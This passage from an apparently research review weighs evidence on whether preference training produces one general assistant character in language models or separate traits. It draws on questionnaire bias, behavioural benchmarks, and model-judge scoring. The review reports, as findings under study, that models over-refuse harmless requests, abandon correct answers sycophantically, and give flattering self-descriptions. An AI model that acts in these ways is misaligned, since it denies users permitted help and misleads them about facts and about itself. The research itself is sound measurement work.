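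One factor and five factors can describe the same data. Suppose six traits form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between groups. The first principal component weights all six equally and explains 63% of the variance, which looks like one general trait. Contreras instead used factor analysis with an oblique rotation, which lines up each factor with a cluster of items and allows the factors to correlate. For these six traits, it would give two factors that correlate at 0.5. Neither result is wrong, because the second represents what the groups share as a correlation between the factors.

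Contreras's other choices also favoured several factors. A parallel analysis suggested 19, many of them small and probably due to method, so Contreras compared only solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. Contreras then kept only the 100 items that loaded on one factor and hardly on the others. This is normal when building a questionnaire, but it discards the items that best show what the factors share.

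The percentages have different denominators too. Plisiecki and colleagues' 47.1% is a share of the variance in 45 summary scores. In the median questionnaire, the first factor accounts for about 30% of the variation in the items, so the shared component probably accounts for roughly 0.30 × 0.47, or 14%, of the variation in individual answers. Contreras's first factor accounts for 8.0% of the variation in individual answers, and all five factors together account for 31.2%. On this rough comparison, the two studies differ much less than "one factor" and "five factors" make it seem.

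Even the independence of guardedness depends on how it is calculated. When Contreras averaged the retained items into one score per model, guardedness correlated at −0.64 with deference, and responsiveness at −0.63 with boldness. Models that describe themselves as good assistants tend to describe themselves as less bold. One would expect this link if a character were involved, but it could equally arise if developers who reward structured, helpful answers also discourage bold ones.

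### Caution and truthfulness come apart

A larger study of behaviour did test a single factor against several. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of 134 models to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, adjusting for item difficulty, and then looked for factors in the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance but reproduced the correlations between the abilities badly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well.

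One of the three was strictness about refusing. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Scores for refusing harmful requests correlated with scores for answering harmless ones at −0.77 to −0.67. Developers don't want an assistant to refuse harmless requests, so this looks like a wary character whose caution spreads beyond the cases they meant to target. A simpler reading is that each model has one threshold for refusing, which training lowers for everything that sounds dangerous.

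Truthfulness was a separate factor, and its correlation with refusal strictness was only 0.01. This fits poorly with the idea that models differ mainly in how close they are to one honest and careful assistant, because the two traits should then rise together.

The contrast with Petrova and Burden probably comes from the scoring. Their rubric gives top marks to a response that keeps its boundaries while staying helpful, and none of their 37 behaviours measures refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses too much can lose marks within a behaviour, but the trade-off between keeping boundaries and being helpful cannot appear as a negative correlation between two behaviours. Using one judge for all 37 may also raise the correlations. The benchmarks in the later study use different judges, including simple text matching, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from the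 judges.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) supports the view that traits are more separate. Across 56 benchmarks, tests that claim to measure the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but tests that claim to measure the same safety concept often did not. The paper does not treat this as a flaw in the benchmarks, since a safety concept may have several dimensions. But if tests of the same concept rank models differently, a general factor found with one set of scenarios may not appear with another.

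### Capability or the developer's training

Capability is another possible source of the general factor. Petrova and Burden tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across the 19 models with an index value, the index correlated at 0.72 with their general factor, so the two share about 52% of their variance. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

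Capability would not have to explain everything to matter a great deal. Suppose it affects each behaviour only through the general factor. Of a typical correlation of 0.54 between two behaviours, capability then supplies 0.54 × 0.52 = 0.28, and the correlation between models of equal capability is

(0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36

The behaviours would still be correlated, but if all correlations were equal, the first component of the adjusted scores would explain around 38% of the variance instead of 55%.

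Other comparisons find much weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools under pressure, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a general quality rating based on users' votes. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), capability correlated at −0.45 with a misalignment measure across the first 21 models, but at only 0.07 across 19 models added later. Because the correlation changed so much with the choice of models, it is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

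In the same audit, the correlations between capability and safety among models from the same organisation varied in sign and averaged close to zero. After adjusting for capability, a model's organisation still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on one safety measure and more than half on the other. These results agree with the clustering on Petrova and Burden's leaderboard and suggest that capability and good behaviour go together across the industry partly because a few companies are strong at both.

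Grouping models by organisation does not isolate the effect of more careful training, because a developer's models also share pretraining text, raters, reward models and often each other's outputs. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 3.82 on Petrova and Burden's scale, while Llama 3.1 405B, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 3.45. A difference in training recipe could explain the smaller model's higher score, but so could the long gap between their release dates.

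### What each hypothesis predicts for larger models

Neither hypothesis includes model size, so predicting its effect requires an extra assumption. For single-character sharpening, the natural assumption is that larger base models portray characters more consistently, so spillover should grow with size. In the earlier worked example, open-mindedness rose by 0.18 because 80% of polite responses and only 20% of impolite ones were open-minded. In a smaller model that portrays characters less consistently, those figures might be 60% and 40%, and the same rise in politeness would increase open-mindedness by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

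That prediction is uncertain because a larger model may also have learned more characters. If one of them is polite and closed-minded, training can select it when it matches the preference data, which reduces the spillover.

If preference training amplifies separate traits, an unrewarded trait should not change at any model size unless the rewarded responses display it. Unrewarded traits might still change in small models because these models cannot distinguish a rewarded feature from others that usually come with it. In that case, larger models should distinguish them better, and their unrewarded traits should change less.

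Average trait scores could rise with size under either account, because a larger model can learn more from the same rewards. A useful test would therefore score models of several sizes before and after preference training, and compare how much the other traits changed once the rewarded trait had changed by the same amount in each model. Perez and colleagues' 2022 study has much of this design, and the more recent studies have parts of it.

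### Several traits over a range of sizes

*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) comes closest to covering enough traits to answer this question. It gave a Big Five questionnaire to the full line of Qwen 2.5 models and collected 11,000 sets of answers from each. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with model size, while neuroticism generally fell. Extraversion and openness stayed roughly level, apart from unstable results in the smallest models.

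This is nearly the pattern that *RealBehavior* found after RLHF in OpenAI's early models. Larger size and preference training may change a questionnaire profile in similar ways, so you can't tell which one produced the change by comparing a small, lightly trained model with a large, heavily trained one. The resemblance could mean that larger models take on the assistant character more fully. It could also mean that they are better at recognising the flattering answer. The bias towards flattering answers itself varies with size.

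Larger models' scores also vary more from one value to another. In *Value Portrait* (2025), the variance across ten value scores rose from 0.002 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.249 in the 14-billion one, and from 0.011 to 0.079 between the 4-billion and 27-billion Gemma 3 models. When a model's scores are almost all the same, noise can hide any links between its values, so links that seem to appear with size may already exist in smaller models.

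Fewer studies have examined how strongly traits are linked than how strong each trait is. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 small open models play personas that differed in agreeableness and measured how sycophantic each persona was. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic. This resembles the covariance across personas that single-character sharpening depends on, although the personas here came from prompts. The link did not strengthen steadily with size. It was clearest between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and neither the smallest model (Qwen 3 0.6B) nor the largest (GPT-OSS 20B) showed a significant link. Those two models also differ in developer and training, so the result is only weak evidence against a link that grows with size.

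Within a model family, scores on Petrova and Burden's leaderboard don't consistently rise with size. Qwen3 rises from 3.31 at 14 billion parameters to 3.77 at 235 billion, with nearly all the gain above 32 billion. Mistral's small, medium and large models score 3.05, 3.16 and 2.92. Contreras sorted 25 models into size tiers and found no reliable difference between tiers on any of the five factors, though tests with so few models could detect only a large effect.

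### Sycophancy and size

The effect of model size has been studied most for sycophancy. Early work found that larger models were more sycophantic, but recent tests on questions with correct answers mostly find the reverse. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models abandon correct answers less often, with most of the improvement between 1 and 10 billion parameters. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) finds that sycophancy on medical questions declines clearly with size in Qwen 3, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and more weakly in Llama 3. Greater knowledge probably explains part of this, since a model that is more certain of a diagnosis is less likely to abandon it, whatever its character.

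Training recipes can matter as much as size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured resistance to sycophancy in Qwen models from three generations. In the newest generation, resistance rose from 2.59 at 2 billion parameters to 6.42 at 4 billion. But a 4-billion-parameter model from the previous generation scored 13.09, about the same as an even older 7-billion-parameter model. Although the paper describes resistance as growing with size, the gap between the two 4-billion-parameter models is larger than the gain from doubling size within the newest generation.

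*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, which the other studies do not. It tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and of Qwen2.5 at 14, 32 and 72 billion. Larger base models were only a little firmer in their answers, whereas post-training multiplied firmness at every size. This fits the levelling-off above 10 billion parameters in the claim-framing study. The paper also concludes that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins, which makes it less likely that one character produces both. However, it compares whole post-training pipelines, so preference training may account for only part of the effect.

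### Holding the recipe constant

Developers usually change the training recipe along with the size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, avoided this by applying one fine-tuning recipe per trait to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The quantity of interest was the compute needed to bring each model to a fixed target, which Canale modelled as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the model's size and α shows how fast the burden grows. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that models stated about themselves. From the smallest model to the largest, a 144-fold increase in size, these exponents imply that the burden falls by about a fifth for truthfulness and grows about elevenfold for dispositions. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, or more than eightyfold, but too uncertain to classify. The first two results held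 up in a second family, Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, although the one for dispositions depended heavily on the smallest model. In Qwen2.5, both exponents also became steeper towards the top of the range.

These burdens grow at different rates, which favours treating the traits separately. If size simply made a model more or less ready to become a good assistant, we would expect the rates to be similar. But the starting points also differ, since a larger base model may already be truthful and still describe itself in alarming ways. The exponents measure how hard each trait is to train, and two traits can differ in difficulty while still affecting each other.

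Earlier findings that Canale collects also show no consistent effect of size. In the vision-language version of Qwen2.5, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while agreement with false claims about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. In another study, of models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, larger models with RLHF were harder to provoke into harmful answers than smaller ones, while models without RLHF showed no trend. The effect of size on that trait therefore depended on preference training, but a researcher who looked only at the models with RLHF would have attributed the trend to size alone.

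Canale's design could also test spillover if it used preference training on matched pairs. Researchers could score the other traits before each run and again once the trained trait reaches its target, then check whether those traits change more in larger models.

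## Do the scores measure traits at all?

Researchers can detect spillover only if a trait score reflects the trait it is named after. Much of the evidence that traits move together comes from questionnaires. A model may answer 4 out of 5 because the statement describes it well, or because it tends to answer 4 regardless of the statement.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire with 300 statements, each in a new conversation. Five of the models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each gave every statement the same rating, even opposites such as worrying about things and keeping their cool. These are extreme cases of response bias, which also accounted for most of the differences among the other 51 models.

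### Separating a trait from a bias

Meyer and colleagues treat an answer as the sum of a trait, a bias and random noise:

answer = m + k · (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and b is the bias, which is positive for a respondent who tends to choose high numbers. The sign k is +1 for a forward-worded item, where a high answer indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-worded item, where it indicates less.

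Take two neuroticism items, "I worry about things" (forward) and "I keep my cool" (reverse), on a five-point scale. A respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 and 2. A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 and 4. If the questionnaire contained only items about worrying, the two would get the same score. With both items, half the difference between the answers gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

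| Answers | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 | (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 | (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1 |

Two answers are too noisy to rely on, so Meyer and colleagues averaged over many. For neuroticism, they used 33 forward items and 27 reverse items.

A respondent's average answer is θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reverse items. The covariance of these two averages across respondents is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise together. The table compares the 56 models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire:

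| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, models | Forward–reverse correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

When noise is small, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across all five traits, it is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Without the five models that never changed their answer, the correlations for models are still between 0.55 and 0.74, so bias accounts for more than three quarters of the variation.

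This share compares models with one another, so it would also be high if training had given every assistant almost the same traits, which could happen if all developers had sharpened the same character. We would then expect the models to cluster at high agreeableness and low neuroticism, but they cluster near the midpoint on all five traits.

Larger models are only slightly less biased. Among the 46 open models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of model size was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased, with an average bias across questionnaires and tasks of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human profile, in which individual biases partly cancel.

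The cause of the bias is unclear. Training that rewards agreement would presumably push models towards "yes", but some models lean towards high answers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues did not test base models, so their results can't show whether preference training increases or reduces the bias.

### How bias creates and hides correlations

Before averaging, researchers flip the answers to reverse-worded items so that a high number always means more of the trait. A forward item then contributes θ + b and a flipped item contributes θ − b. If a share q of the items is reverse-worded, the score is

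score = θ + (1 − 2q) · b

plus noise. The bias cancels when exactly half the items are reverse-worded, and enters in full when none are. For two traits measured with the same bias, where the bias is unrelated to either trait,

Cov(score₁, score₂) = Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + (1 − 2q₁)(1 − 2q₂) · Var(b)

Suppose bias accounts for 80% of the variation, as it roughly does in models. Ignoring noise, two traits would then appear to correlate as follows:

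| Reverse-worded items in both questionnaires | Measured correlation when the true one is 0 | Measured correlation when the true one is −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| 40% | 0.14 | −0.55 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.80 |

Bias can create a correlation between unrelated traits, hide a strong one, or reverse its sign. With twenty unrelated traits and no reverse-worded items, the first principal component would explain 81% of the variance.

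Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They combined the five Big Five scales with 24 measures of attitudes to risk and calculated the average correlation between items within each measure. Across the 29 measures, this average was lower when more of the items were reverse-worded, a relationship that was much stronger in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). Measures with few or no reverse-worded items had an average correlation of 0.61, high enough for a psychologist to conclude that they measured one coherent trait. In balanced measures it was near zero, so removing the bias didn't reveal a trait that these items could measure. The pattern held under ten ways of asking the questions, including showing earlier items and reversing the answer scale.

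Replacing ratings with choices doesn't solve the problem. In a lottery task, a cautious model should pick the safer gamble whether its label is A or B, but a model that favours one label will seem cautious on some questions and reckless on others. Meyer and colleagues found large biases in such tasks too. In one task, however, the risky option's position depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that was cautious about gains and bold about losses would also have looked biased.

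One precaution is to check each model's answers before interpreting them. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows this idea from clinical psychology and applies it to confidence. Twenty models answered 524 questions and then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Four failed the check. One of them, Qwen 80B Think, kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, so its decisions gave almost no information about whether it was right. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. The check's thresholds still need testing on other models, and confidence is not a personality trait. Checking for extreme cases also wouldn't fix the personality scores, because their bias remained after Meyer and colleagues removed the most obvious cases.

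### Answers that make a good impression

Balanced wording does not correct for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model with a true neuroticism of 3 might present itself as calmer than it is, answering 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool". The formulas above would then give a trait level of 2 and a bias of 0. Meyer and colleagues point out that social desirability counts as part of the trait in their model, because it pushes answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions.

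This is a particular problem for testing whether preference training sharpens a single character. A model that picks the answers that look best will describe itself as agreeable, conscientious, open and calm, and so may a model that has become a pleasant assistant. Several scores change together in both cases.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured the effect in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* by having nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. The models filled in a questionnaire twice as each person, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the scores moved in the desirable direction for all nine models on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

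The researchers then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits and were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. The model had to say which statement described it better, and by how much. Since it could no longer endorse every attractive statement, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

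Forced choice can introduce its own error. If researchers count points for each trait, every respondent gets the same total, so a gain on one trait means a loss on another. Scores for five unrelated traits with equal variances would then correlate at −0.25 on average. Okada and colleagues avoid this by using a statistical model that puts each trait on a separate scale. In the model, each statement's appeal depends on the respondent's trait level, and the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements.

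The paired format recovered the intended profiles less accurately than ratings did, although most of its correlations with those profiles were at least 0.5. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The larger limitation is that the experiment tested prompted characters told to fake their answers. It shows how far social desirability can move the scores, but not how far it moves them when an assistant answers as itself. A natural next step would be to give the paired questionnaire to checkpoints from before and after preference training. If agreeableness and conscientiousness still rose together, social desirability would be a less likely explanation.

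### Self-description and behaviour

If a questionnaire measures a trait, its scores should predict what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models five tests of behaviour:

- a card game that measures risk-taking
- a word-association task that measures stereotyping
- questions that compare a model's confidence with its accuracy
- a check on whether that confidence stays the same when the model reviews its answer
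- moral dilemmas that show whether the model gives way to a user's opinion

The expected direction of each link between a trait and a task came from studies of people. For example, more self-regulation should go with less risk-taking. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

The largest models did better. The share of links with the expected sign was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. With 12 models, the chance that at least one would pass such a test by luck is about one in four, so this is only weak evidence that self-knowledge improves with size.

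The figures for individual models also come from a demanding test, because Han and colleagues looked for links in how each model's scores varied across prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. A model that always described itself as agreeable and always gave in to the user would show no link, because neither score would vary. Comparing different models could still reveal one.

They also tried changing the traits directly. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little effect on sycophancy, which rose significantly under only some wordings of the instruction. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, however, found that agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of 13 models, so the result may depend on how researchers write the persona.

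Among tuned models without a special persona, those with higher self-regulation scores also tended to score higher on agreeableness and openness. But models told to be self-regulated reported less of both, with their other scores held constant. So even within a questionnaire, the correlation between traits didn't predict the spillover from changing one of them. The researchers used prompts to change the trait, and preference training could have a different effect.

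Contreras made the comparison between models, using 25 of them and traits that suit language models better than the Big Five. Each model responded five times to 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations. Three model judges rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations between the three sets of scores were:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
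|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings lowers the correlation, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

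Verbosity is the partial exception, but with 25 models its correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

When Contreras replaced the questionnaire's statements with short scenarios and a choice of four replies, the models' new rankings were unrelated to their original ones (average r = −0.07). This counts somewhat against the idea of one character that persists across settings. A model may instead behave one way in surveys and another in conversations, in which case its survey answers reveal little about the character that users meet.

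### When the judge is a model

Behavioural scores avoid these problems, but most large studies use a language model as the judge. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5, and checked its scores by asking people to rate 50 of the conversations behind their general factor, with five raters for each conversation. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores and differed from them by an average of 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

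The judge and the people agreed much less about the reasons. Each scenario listed specific good and bad behaviours to look for. Agreement on which ones occurred, measured by an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.69 for the good behaviours and 0.11 for the bad ones. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the lists may have been unclear. But we would also expect this result if the judge formed a general impression of each response and then looked for reasons.

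A general impression that raised or lowered all of a model's scores together would create correlations between traits, and it could easily go undetected in the validation. Suppose these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across models, or a variance of 0.09. Scores for individual conversations have a variance of about 1.9, so the shifts would account for less than 5% of it. But the overall scores of the 24 models have a variance of only 0.23, so the same shifts would account for nearly 40% of the variance between models.

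Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 conversations. Their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. GPT-5.2 was 0.63 points harsher on average, which wouldn't affect correlations between traits if the gap were the same for every model. All three judges preferred Claude models by similar amounts, so there is little sign that Claude favoured its own family. But the comparison can't rule out a preference that all three judges share, and Petrova and Burden warn of shared blind spots.

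Contreras's results for responsiveness, the broad "good assistant" trait, offer some evidence that models share a preference. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. No judge rated models from its own company, and adjusting for length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't remove the agreement. Perhaps models have absorbed a common idea of a good assistant, which influences how they describe themselves and judge others.

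The case is not strong, because the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.04 in a single uncorrected test, and the judges agreed more with people than with self-reports on the other four traits. Length is a clearer source of false links between traits. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

### Which earlier correlations survive

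The large shared component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires is weak evidence that traits are linked. Response bias could produce much of it. A habit of choosing high numbers can't explain all of it, because the models that reported more inner life also agreed less with flattering statements. But the questionnaires measure how models describe themselves, not how they behave. The same limit applies to the links between Contreras's factors, such as the one between responsiveness and low boldness.

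Han and colleagues found stronger links between Big Five traits and self-regulation after tuning, but these links are also doubtful evidence of traits. Response bias can't explain all of them, since it would tend to make neuroticism rise with self-regulation, but social desirability still could.

Lee and colleagues' multiple-choice test avoids bias towards agreement, but random choices would still pull its scores towards 50%. Zephyr's scores for neuroticism, agreeableness and openness all moved closer to 50% after DPO, so the model may just have answered less consistently. Only extraversion, which hardly changed, doesn't fit this explanation.

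Petrova and Burden's general factor probably partly reflects real differences in models' overall conduct, since people broadly agree with the judge about which responses are good. But its strength is uncertain, because capability and the judge's general impression could both inflate it.

The refusal results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are the most secure. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so better scores on one test went with worse scores on the other. A judge with a favourable general impression of a model would have raised both scores, producing the opposite pattern. A grader that counted every hedged answer as a refusal could have strengthened the link, but the hedging would still be the models' own behaviour. The near-zero correlation between strictness about refusing and truthfulness is less certain, because noise and differences between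 graders can hide a real link.

Blank and colleagues' sycophancy results also hold up well, because they are based on how often a model abandoned a correct answer, not on how it described itself. However, they cover only one trait.
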